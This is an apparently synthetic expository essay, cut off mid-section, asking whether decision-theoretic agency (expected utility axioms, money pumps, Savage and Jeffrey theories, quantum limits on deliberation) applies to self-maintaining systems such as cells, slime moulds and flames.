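# Whether decision-theoretic notions of agency apply to physical and biological systems that sustain themselves

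## Decision-makers, self-maintaining systems and the question of how they relate

Decision theory studies choice between options whose results are uncertain. It treats an agent as a chooser whose choices are consistent enough that an observer can describe it as pursuing the best result it can expect. Biology and physics also study self-maintaining systems, above all living cells, which continue to exist only through their own activity. Writers in all these fields use the word "agent", and in familiar cases both descriptions fit, since a person who weighs up a job offer also has to eat to stay alive. In other cases, only one description seems to fit. A thermostat seems purposeful when it switches a heater on and off, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence, while a candle flame keeps itself burning but doesn't seem to decide anything.

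Philosophers, biologists and physicists disagree about whether the decision-theoretic notion of agency applies to self-maintaining systems, and about whether maintaining oneself has anything to do with being an agent. Some of the disagreement is about what simple organisms do, but much of it arises because people use the word "agent" for different purposes.

### Options, preferences and utilities

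The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory with a walker who has to decide whether to take an umbrella or leave it at home. She cannot control whether it rains. Her choice and the weather together determine whether she ends up dry but encumbered, wet, or dry and unencumbered. She most prefers the outcome in which she is dry and unencumbered, and least prefers the one in which she is wet. Each outcome has a utility, a number that is higher for the outcomes she prefers.

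Suppose the utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and encumbered, and 0 for wet, and that the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability if she takes that option:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she does better to take it. If the utilities change from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are still ranked the same way. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she does better to leave it.

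So the numbers must carry some information beyond the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes where it comes from, in a method due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The walker is offered a choice between her middle outcome for certain and a lottery between her best and worst outcomes, and the chance of winning is adjusted until she is indifferent. On the first set of utilities that chance is one half, because 5 lies halfway between 0 and 10. On the second it is one third, because 4 lies a third of the way from 2 to 8. Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery of this kind with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so she should refuse it if she has the first set of utilities and accept it if she has the second.

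Utilities in this sense summarize which gambles a chooser would take. They need not measure pleasure or money, and the walker need not calculate anything, so the theory can also apply to systems other than people. If a system's choices meet certain consistency conditions, called axioms, then suitable utilities exist and one can describe the system as maximizing their expected value, whatever goes on inside it.

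How far decision-theoretic notions of agency apply to self-maintaining systems depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with choices, or with dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which explains the choice. The difference rarely shows in people, but it matters greatly for a slime mould. If preferences are judgements, an organism that makes no judgements has no preferences, and there is little left to investigate. Experiments on the rationality of simple organisms therefore have to use the economists' definition.

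### Lasting and keeping going

A rock lasts because breaking up the arrangement of its parts takes energy, and it would last even in a sealed box. Campbell (2008), in *A process-based model for an interactive ontology*, calls such things energy wells and contrasts them with systems that can persist only by interacting with their surroundings.

In a sealed box, differences in temperature and concentration even out until nothing further changes, a condition physicists call thermodynamic equilibrium. A cell needs such differences to live, so it cannot last long in a sealed box. Its membrane leaks and its molecules break down, so it has to spend energy pumping substances back and building replacements. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* sets out the classic account, in which the cell is a network of chemical reactions whose products take part in the same network. The cell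 remains a distinct thing only as long as this continues "under permanent turnover of matter". When the energy supply fails, the cell dies and eventually becomes, in the words of *Cognition from life*, "an indistinguishable part of the environment".

A self-maintaining system is a system away from equilibrium whose own activity helps maintain the conditions for its existence. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, in *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, points out that many laboratory systems stay far from equilibrium only because external pumps feed them chemicals. A candle flame, by contrast, helps sustain itself by keeping the temperature above the combustion threshold, vaporizing wax into fuel, and creating an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste.

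This shows that self-maintenance is not the same as life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about defining life by its use of energy, since fire uses energy too. Bickhard distinguishes the bacterium from the flame by its recursive self-maintenance, meaning that it changes how it maintains itself as conditions change. Lundh (2025) notes in *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, a review of Bickhard's later book, that the flame has no other way to keep going when the wax runs low. A bacterium, by contrast, swims in a run, then tumbles into a more or less random new direction. It tends to keep running while the sugar around it is increasing and to tumble when the sugar decreases. This can go wrong, since the bacterium will also swim towards saccharin.

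Yet Bickhard denies that the bacterium chooses. Its condition triggers one movement or the other, and "it has no choice." His example of a chooser is a frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk at the same time, and has to decide between flicking its tongue and jumping into the water. The two notions of agency begin to conflict here, because Bickhard judges by the mechanism inside the bacterium, while an economist who infers preferences from behaviour doesn't need to know the mechanism. For that economist, the bacterium may count as having a preference if it reliably ends up where there is more sugar.

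In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, the physicists Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) make a comparison that puts the line in a different place. They ask what happens to a system if one scrambles the match between it and its surroundings. If rocks are swapped between fields, they are about as intact after a year as they would have been anyway. If hurricanes are moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cold air, they are doing about as well an hour later as before. But if birds that remember where they hid food are moved to random places, more of them will die within the year. The birds' survival depends on information about their particular environment, while the hurricane's hardly does, at least over an hour, even though physically a hurricane is much more like a bird than like a rock.

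Kolchinsky and Wolpert also give a reason for connecting the two ideas. Economists and statisticians usually assign a goal to the system they study, and information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert hold that a system that actively maintains itself has self-maintenance as its own goal. If that is right, self-maintenance could be a source for the utilities, which decision theory leaves unspecified. That premise is open to serious doubt. A flame's heat helps keep it alight, but it is not obvious what anyone learns by adding that burning is the flame's goal.

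### Seven awkward cases

The same few examples come up again and again in these arguments, because each of them embarrasses somebody.

- A rock persists for ages and does nothing. Any test of agency that looks only at how long a thing lasts will let it in.
- A thermostat senses the temperature and acts on it, but its target comes from whoever set the dial, and it would hang on the wall just as well with the power off.
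- A candle flame meets the definition of a self-maintaining system, and hardly anyone wants to call it an agent.
- A hurricane draws on a flow of energy and holds together as a recognizable thing for days, which is trouble for anyone who hopes to mark off agents by their thermodynamics. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) deals with it briskly: living things have goals, but "hurricanes just are."
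- A bacterium adjusts its behaviour in ways that serve its own upkeep, through a mechanism so simple that one may doubt whether it selects anything.
- A slime mould has no neurons at all, yet it will grow towards one food and not another. It produces the data of choice without any organ of choice.
- The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does have a nervous system, of about 300 neurons. Biologists have mapped the wiring, so with the worm one can fairly ask what the word "preference" adds to the diagram.

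### Four senses of "agent", and two reasons to use the word

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, distinguishes four senses of the word "agent". A minimal agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. A thing does something when the immediate cause lies inside it, so a rat's paw movement towards a lever is the rat's behaviour unless a scientist moves the paw. Hearts and mitochondria are agents by this test, while a species that goes extinct is not.

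In artificial intelligence, an intelligent agent is one that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Thermostats and practically all organisms qualify. A rational agent, in the economists' sense, makes choices that are consistent enough to count as maximizing utility. This is the decision-theoretic agent, and Okasha thinks that many animals could qualify, such as butterflies that select a plant to lay their eggs on. An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. People and perhaps many other vertebrates are intentional agents, but a bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not, because it does not believe that the oxygen lies ahead.

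Others draw the boundaries of agency differently. *Biological Agency: Its Subjective Foundations and a Large-Scale Taxonomy* reserves the word for conscious organisms, which excludes thermostats and mosquitoes, while *Mind Everywhere* includes cells and social groups. Another definition, summarized in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, requires a distinct individual that is the source of its own activity and acts by its own norms. It is more useful to ask, as Okasha does, what people want the word for than to collect more definitions.

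Okasha finds two motives for describing organisms as agents. Some writers want to say what distinguishes organisms from rocks, and also from organs and ecosystems. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* is a clear example, since it defines agency as the organism's autonomous activity in maintaining its life functions. Other writers want to explain and predict evolved behaviour, and find it helpful to treat an animal as if it were pursuing a goal sensibly.

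The different motives require different senses of the word. For evolved behaviour, Okasha recommends the rational or the intentional sense. The intelligent sense comes closest to capturing what is distinctive about organisms, but it also fits the vertebrate immune system, so it doesn't single out the whole organism. Okasha thinks the problem is that none of the four senses captures autonomy. Self-maintenance might supply what is missing, which suggests that some disputes between decision theorists and theorists of self-maintenance are only apparent. Decision theorists could prove that worms obey the axioms without explaining what sets organisms apart, and a good theory of how cells keep themselves going wouldn't show that cells maximize anything.

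### Real agents and as-if agents

The two motives rest on a distinction between being an agent and only acting like one. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist may say that the bees want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha thinks that the bee does not really want anything and is obeying its hormonal impulses, and that the talk of wanting is a metaphor for what the behaviour evolved to achieve. The metaphor can easily mislead, as it does with hunting *Portia* spiders. They seem to plan detours around obstacles, even losing sight of their prey on the way, but experiments found that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

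The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that there is a sharp line between genuine and as-if intentions. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, but adds that there can be clear cases on either side of a blurred line. He also points out that if a creature had no intentions but behaved in all respects as if it did, no observation of its behaviour could reveal that it lacked them. Tests of the axioms on slime moulds or worms can therefore show at most that the organism is an as-if agent.

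Treating an organism as an agent presupposes that its traits serve a single overall goal, a condition Okasha calls unity of purpose. An organism can fail to meet this condition. For example, a certain liver fluke needs to get into a sheep, and an ant that carries it climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to swallow it. The ant's foraging serves the ant but its climbing serves the fluke, so a biologist who looked for one goal behind both would not understand the ant's behavior.

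DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject the stronger claim that organisms really are agents. They argue that feedback mechanisms which evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better, and that nothing suggests the idea will advance experimental research. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticize, told Quanta Magazine that they had misunderstood the proposal, which involves neither conscious desire nor anything beyond physical processes. Her reply answers the charge of mysticism, but it is open to Okasha's complaint in the same article that "agency" is often just a fancy word for an organism's ability to vary its responses. Defenders of real agency therefore have to identify what a flexible organism has that a flexible thermostat lacks.

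### Three questions

Three questions need separate answers. One is whether the axioms describe real systems. This is largely an experimental question. For example, researchers can offer an organism pairs of foods and see whether its choices are consistent.

Another question is what separates an agent from the rest of the world. In the umbrella problem, the walker and the weather are already separate. Physics does not provide that division in advance, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert have to split the world into a system and an environment before they can measure anything. The choice of split may affect whether there is an agent at all.

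The remaining question, whether self-maintenance should count towards being an agent, is only partly factual, because the answer depends on which of Okasha's two motives one has. If self-maintenance is required, a thermostat, for example, is not an agent, however well it regulates the room. Anyone who drops the requirement has to explain in what sense the thermostat's goal is its own, or why it doesn't need to be.

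## What the axioms of decision theory demand of a real system

A slime mould that always grows towards the richer of two foods has passed only an easy test. The axioms also cover gambles, and they cover options the organism has never met. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley states the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern in their usual modern form. Write A ≻ B if a system prefers A to B, A ~ B if it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B if either is the case. Write pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Then for all lotteries A, B and C:

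- **Completeness:** A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Independence:** if A ≻ B and 0 < p < 1, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem, a system's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a utility such that the system always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The system's choices determine these utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which the observer can choose freely. Utilities therefore can't be compared between individuals without further assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Even if two worms made the same choices in every test, we couldn't conclude that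 a meal matters equally to both.

### Ranking options it will never meet

The theorem requires a large set of options, because every mixture of two lotteries in the set must also be in it. A worm that chooses between two foods must therefore also have a preference between the worse food for certain and, say, a 37 per cent chance of the better one, even though it will never face most choices of this kind.

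Johan Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. On this view, an agent doesn't need to store a ranking of every pair of options, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need to store every sum that its small procedure can produce. Gustafsson has mental rankings in mind, but the idea also applies to dispositions to choose. A bacterium's rule for running and tumbling is a small procedure that covers any sugar gradient the cell can sense, but nothing it can't sense. Whether the bacterium's preferences are complete therefore depends on which options the observer includes.

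Defining preferences as choices may not guarantee Completeness, even though an organism always ends up choosing something. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the defence that "people, in the end, make choices", and sides with its critics. Thornley explains that a system can lack a strict preference either because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, which means that it ranks neither option at least as high as the other. A single choice doesn't show which is the case, but improving one option slightly can help tell them apart. Suppose a slime mould grows towards a sugary food and a protein-rich food equally often, and the experimenter adds a little sugar to the first. If the slime mould was indifferent, it should now prefer the improved food. If it still divides its choices evenly, it may have a gap, and so violate Completeness, or it may have failed to detect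 the extra sugar.

Limited senses can also lead to violations of Transitivity. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but not between one and three, which violates Transitivity. An organism that compares concentrations with a sensor that can't detect small differences is liable to violate it in the same way.

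Dropping Completeness in response creates another problem. Suppose an animal prefers one meal to another if and only if it contains both more sugar and more protein, and judges gambles by their average content. A coin toss between 3 units of sugar alone and 3 units of protein alone averages 1.5 units of each, so the animal prefers it to a guaranteed meal with 1 unit of each. Yet it prefers neither prize to the guaranteed meal. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that, over a rich enough set of options, incomplete preferences that satisfy Independence conflict with the principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second.

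### Ignoring what two gambles share

Independence means that a chooser ignores whatever two gambles have in common. (It differs from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding a third option doesn't change the ranking of the first two.) People often violate it, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one lottery pays $2,400 on each of 100 tickets, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, and nothing on the last. Many people choose the certain $2,400. If those 66 tickets pay nothing in both lotteries, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the $2,500 lottery. Both lotteries changed in the same way, so by Independence the preference should have stayed the same.

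A common explanation is that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain $2,400. If "nothing, with regret" counts as a separate outcome, the choices no longer violate the axiom. A worm probably doesn't feel regret, but a biologist who wanted to defend the axiom could easily find some other difference between the two situations.

### When nobody states the odds

Organisms outside laboratories don't get lotteries with known probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. He started with states of the world, which the chooser cannot control, and outcomes, which it cares about. An act is any assignment of an outcome to every state, and an event is a set of states. In words, his axioms are:

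- **P1:** preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- **P2, the sure-thing principle:** if two acts have the same outcomes outside an event E, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- **P3, state neutrality:** the chooser ranks outcomes X and Y in the same way given any event as it does overall, unless the event is null, which means that given that event it is indifferent between all acts.
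- **P4:** which of two events the chooser would rather stake a prize on does not depend on what the prize is.
- **P5:** the chooser is not indifferent between all acts.
- **P6:** if the chooser prefers g to f, then for any outcome X one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that replacing the outcome of either act with X on any one of them doesn't change the preference.

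If the axioms hold, the system can be represented as maximizing expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

To rank X and Y overall, the chooser has to compare constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. A crumb is worth more to a starving animal than to a full one, so if hunger is one of the states, food violates state neutrality. The usual fix is to include hunger in the outcome, as in "eats a crumb while starving". But acts include all assignments of outcomes to states, so there must then be an act by which the animal eats a crumb while starving in states where it is full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about drinking lemonade in hot weather, and calls it an internal tension in Savage's framework. In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision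 theory* (2018), Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of different value are enough if one assigns utilities only to finite gambles. The animal would still need two outcomes that it could have in every state.

Death is harder to accommodate. Suppose the outcomes are amounts of food in an animal's burrow tomorrow morning, and one possible event is a frost that kills it overnight. No amount of food is any use to a dead animal, so given the frost it is indifferent between all acts. This makes the frost a null event, to which Savage's theorem assigns a probability of zero. The animal's choices may satisfy all six axioms, and an observer who applied the theorem would conclude that the animal is certain there will be no deadly frost. Making death an outcome instead of part of a state avoids this problem. But the constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, would then include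 one that leaves the animal alive and fed even in the frost that kills it.

The sure-thing principle raises a further difficulty, particularly for self-maintaining systems, because it is reasonable only if the acts don't change the probabilities of the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who is thinking of quitting. Smoking affects how long she lives, so her lifespan can't serve as a state, and Savage would need one such as her body's propensity to react to smoke. A cell is always in the smoker's position, because what it does now affects what condition it will be in later. An observer can perhaps always find suitable states, but only by knowing beforehand what the cell treats as independent of its own acts, which is part of what the theorem was supposed to reveal.

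The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided these problems by giving up the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory all of them are propositions, and an act is just a proposition that the chooser can make true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the different ways in which p could be true, the desirability of p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

The probabilities depend on p, so an act may affect the chance of dying. The theory doesn't need nonsensical acts either. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for it. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, over a set of propositions that one can always divide further. They must also satisfy two new axioms:

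- **Averaging:** if p and q cannot both be true, "p or q" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse.
- **Impartiality:** suppose that p and q are equally good and cannot both be true. Take a third proposition r that is incompatible with both and not equally good. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", the same must hold for every other such r.

The idea behind Impartiality is that the test with r shows whether p and q are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

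A serious drawback of Bolker's theorem for the study of organisms is that the same preferences may fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely. Economists have largely ignored the theory, perhaps for this reason, and a biologist who has only an animal's choices to go on faces the same problem. Jeffrey's chooser also ranks propositions that it can't make true, such as that it will rain tomorrow. A person can report such a ranking, but a slime mould can't express one by growing towards something.

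### Full, Half and Dead

The continuity axiom requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of death in exchange for any outcome it prefers to its current one. Suppose an animal may end the day Full, Half full or Dead, and prefers them in that order. If it satisfies the axioms, there is some probability p below 1 at which it is indifferent between being Half full for certain and a gamble that leaves it Full with probability p and Dead otherwise. If Full has utility 1 and Dead has utility 0, then Half full has utility p. If p is 0.999, the animal will risk death for a fuller stomach whenever the risk is below one in a thousand.

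Now suppose that the animal never accepts an added risk of death, however small, but still prefers Full to Half when both are safe. No utility function can describe these preferences. The animal refuses the gamble at every p below 1, so the utility of Half would have to exceed every number below 1, which means it would be at least 1. But the animal prefers Full, whose utility is 1, so the utility of Half would also have to be less than 1.

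This animal compares options by their chance of survival and uses food only to break ties, a rule that satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. Describing its preferences requires two numbers for each option, the first of which always takes priority. Philosophers have defended such lexicographic utilities for dealing with catastrophes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection is that they are too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm to be avoided comes in degrees. The animal has a similar problem, since it would give up any amount of food to reduce its risk of death by one in a trillion.

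An animal that only maximizes its chance of survival, by contrast, obeys every axiom. Its utility is 1 if it is alive and 0 if it is dead, so it is indifferent between Full and Half as final outcomes. But suppose the final outcome is whether it is alive in the morning, and it survives the night with probability 0.99 if full and 0.90 if half-full. In the evening it will act as if Full were worth 0.99, Half 0.90 and Dead 0. It will accept the gamble whenever p × 0.99 is greater than 0.90, or p is above about 0.91, so it will accept a risk of immediate death of up to about 9 per cent to fill its stomach. Whether it appears to prefer Full to Half therefore depends on which time the observer treats as final.

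In practice this animal would be hard to distinguish from the one that uses food to break ties. Almost anything an animal does changes its chance of survival a little, so exact ties would be rare.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though they think they would never accept a chance of dying in return for $10. An animal that leaves its shelter to feed takes the same kind of gamble. These choices are some evidence that organisms satisfy Continuity, but no experiment could show that an organism violates it, because an animal that refuses a risk of one in a million might still accept one in a billion.

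Gustafsson argues against violations with an example in which someone prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. Such a person would pay the same fixed price to remove any risk of death, however small. He finds this irrational, though he concedes that the principle behind this may be less plausible than those he uses for the other axioms. Applying the example to an organism raises a more practical difficulty, because spending energy to remove a risk increases the organism's chance of starving. If the risk removed is smaller than the risk added, an organism that puts survival first would not spend the energy.

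### Who would run the pump?

The best-known argument for the axioms is that violating them makes a chooser exploitable. Suppose a chooser holds A, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An exploiter offers it C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a small fee. The chooser accepts each trade and ends up with A again, minus the fee. The exploiter can repeat this and use the chooser as a money pump.

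A chooser that foresaw the whole series would take C and stop there, so Gustafsson constructs a pump that also works on choosers with foresight. The exploiter first offers to leave for a small payment. If the chooser refuses, the exploiter will offer B for A, and if it refuses that too, C for A. At the last step the chooser would take C. Knowing this, it would treat the middle step as a choice between B and C, and take B. So at the start it is choosing between B and A minus the payment. Because the payment is small, it still prefers A minus the payment to B, so it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

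Gustafsson needs several premises to conclude from this that the preferences are irrational, and most of them look different when the chooser is a simple organism.

1. *If the chooser prefers one thing to another, it would give up at least a little for it.* An animal that spends energy on reaching better food plausibly meets this condition.
2. *The chooser knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last.* Presumably no slime mould does this. The cruder pump would work on it, but as Thornley notes, one can then blame the loss on its ignorance instead of its preferences.
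3. *Only the options that remain open matter to a choice.* An organism with no memory of what it has passed up satisfies this automatically.
4. *It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.* "Knowingly" excludes most of the living world.
5. *The series of offers is possible.*
6. *If preferences would force a chooser into irrationality in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.*

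Because of the last premise, Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone ever meets an exploiter. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But for a worm, only the likely effects matter. A parasite or a competitor could in principle profit from a worm's cyclic preferences, but only by presenting the right options in the right order.

The worm could also lose energy without an exploiter. If it crawls from patch A to patch C, then to B, then back to A, each time because it prefers the next patch, it uses up energy and ends where it started. This requires the worm to keep comparing the patches two at a time, which seems possible for a creature with a simple nervous system, but somebody would have to check whether worms do this.

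Competition also doesn't always eliminate choosers that violate the axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Laibson and Yariv's work on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory, and von Widekind's work on how such preferences can be evolutionarily stable.

A more modest use of money pumps is to measure inconsistency, which requires no actual exploiter. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a record of what a consumer bought at various prices to calculate the most money an ideal trader could have extracted. The larger the sum, the further the consumer is from maximizing a utility function of a certain simple form. A biologist could try the same with an animal that works for its food, using effort in place of price, to measure how inconsistent the animal is rather than only whether it is inconsistent.

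### Thornley's objection and the replies

Writers on AI safety have often made a stronger claim than Gustafsson's. They say that coherence theorems prove that any agent not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability would accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

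A critic in the comments replied with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can use it as a money pump. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go back to the first, because otherwise someone else could profit from the round trip. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The critic acknowledged that having a price for every switch amounts to assuming Completeness, and that one might object that there is no one to run the pump.

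The remaining axiom, Completeness, rules out preferential gaps. Suppose an agent has such a gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might trade A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than it started, but its preferences don't force it to. Thornley suggests that it could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against a preference.

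Gustafsson has a longer money pump that is meant to force the agent to pay. It assumes that options no longer open don't matter. He argues that once A is gone, having turned it down is a sunk cost and gives the agent no reason to avoid A−. To some extent he and Thornley are answering different questions, since Gustafsson asks what rationality requires and Thornley asks what advanced artificial agents will do. For Thornley's purpose, it is enough that the policy is available and that the agents have good reason to follow it.

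Later work has mostly supported Thornley on the mathematics. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), proves that a certain choice rule makes agents with incomplete preferences immune to all pumps that force them to pay. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general. But a commenter on Petersen's post objected that an agent using the rule makes one arbitrary choice at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. *Why Not Subagents* makes the related claim that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley replied that the argument for this considers only one short-sighted rule, under which a system refuses any trade that looks worse according to any of its several utility functions.

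Thornley's policy requires an agent to remember the options it has turned down. A bacterium compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a moment ago, but it keeps no record of rejected options, so it couldn't follow the policy. An organism with a better memory might follow it, and its choices would then depend on its history. An experimenter who tested that organism only after it had settled into a habit could mistake a preferential gap for a preference.

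### Requirements and descriptions

Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* (2016) traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two very different lines of thought, one about how people ought to act and the other about what action is and what it reveals about the actor's mind. The axioms play a different part in each. If Independence is a requirement of rationality, a person with Allais's preferences has made a mistake, and she might change her mind when someone explains it to her. If Independence is part of a description of slime moulds, a slime mould that violates it has made no mistake, and the description is wrong.

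Money-pump arguments support the axioms as requirements, but to predict that organisms will obey them, one must also assume that violations deprive organisms of something they need and that learning or natural selection removes the harmful behaviour. These assumptions may hold for only some of the axioms. A worm that circles between three patches uses up energy, while one with a preferential gap between two equally nourishing foods may lose nothing.

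A description also has to be capable of being wrong. If an observer may add regret or hunger to the outcomes whenever the choices look inconsistent, every organism obeys the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision theorists accept this and treat expected utility theory as a way of organizing what one knows about a chooser's beliefs and desires. Others restrict how one may describe outcomes. Gustafsson, for example, treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule can't be applied to a worm, because nobody knows what rationality requires of worms. The experimenter has to use biological knowledge instead, such as what the worm can sense and what affects its condition. Suppose a worm chooses one food when it is hungry and another when it is full. Its choices are consistent only if hunger is part of the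 outcome, so the experimenter has to decide whether to include hunger before the worm chooses.

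## What making a decision requires of matter and energy

The axioms concern only what a system chooses or would choose. Two machines could make identical choices even though one calculates expected utilities and the other looks up its responses in a list, and the representation theorems would apply equally to both. The theorems therefore don't specify what a physical system must contain to choose *by* expected utility, or what resources it uses in choosing.

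Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) set three conditions for agency in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use the model to predict the likely results of each available action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus, which would give her exercise but might get her wet, or take the bus, which might be late.

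A bacterium that runs and tumbles presumably fails these conditions, since it doesn't compare what would happen if it ran with what would happen if it tumbled. Adlam and colleagues know that biologists use looser notions of agency, some of which equate it with self-maintenance, but they are interested in the kind of deliberation that people engage in. They hold that this deliberation depends on copying. The walker has to copy information about the weather into her head without changing the weather. Then she needs a fresh copy of her model for each action, so that imagining the walk doesn't use up what she needs to imagine the bus ride. This requirement is easy to overlook because ordinary computers copy information so easily.

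### Why a quantum deliberator gets stuck

Quantum systems can't copy so freely. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩, or in a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, which a measurement will find to be 0 with probability |a|². Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly, turning them into |00⟩ and |11⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that the machine treats each part of a superposition as it would treat that part alone. It therefore turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into

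a|00⟩ + b|11⟩,

whereas two genuine copies would be

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

The two expressions agree only if a or b is zero, so no machine can copy every unknown state. Physicists call this result the no-cloning theorem.

Adlam and colleagues define a purely quantum system as one that undergoes neither collapse nor decoherence, the process by which contact with a large environment drives a system towards a particular set of states. They argue that such a system fails at each stage.

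1. *Modelling.* The agent can't copy an unknown state from its surroundings. It can swap the state into its memory, but then its model describes something that is no longer out there.
2. *Evaluation.* Trying an action on the stored state uses that state up. Trying two actions in superposition doesn't help, because the agent can't tell which result came from which action.
3. *Selection.* Suppose the surroundings happen to contain as many identical copies as the agent needs. It wants to put a qubit into the state |0⟩, and it tries each of two actions on a copy. If one trial yields exactly |0⟩ and the other exactly |1⟩, a fixed circuit can apply the successful action to a third copy. But linearity then dictates what the circuit does with all the intermediate results. In general it applies a mixture of both actions and leaves the third copy entangled with the records of the trials.

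In one example, the unknown qubit has a 0.75 chance of passing a test for |0⟩, and the agent can either leave it alone or flip it. After the circuit has deliberated, the chance falls to 0.625, so the agent would have done better to leave the qubit alone without deliberating.

Imperfect copies don't help much. The best machine for making two copies of any qubit gives each copy a 5/6 chance of passing a test for the original state. That chance falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows, while a state picked at random has an average chance of 1/2. The agent's models therefore get worse as it compares more actions.

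### Four ways to resist the argument

The selection step looks the weakest. It assumes an unlimited supply of copies but allows only one trial per action. With a hundred trials of each action, a circuit could count the successes without measurement and apply the action that had more. Unless the two actions were almost equally good, it would nearly always apply the better one. Some entanglement would remain, so the choice would never be perfect, but the condition requires only reliability. Repeated trials don't help an agent whose surroundings contain no copies, which Adlam and colleagues consider the realistic case.

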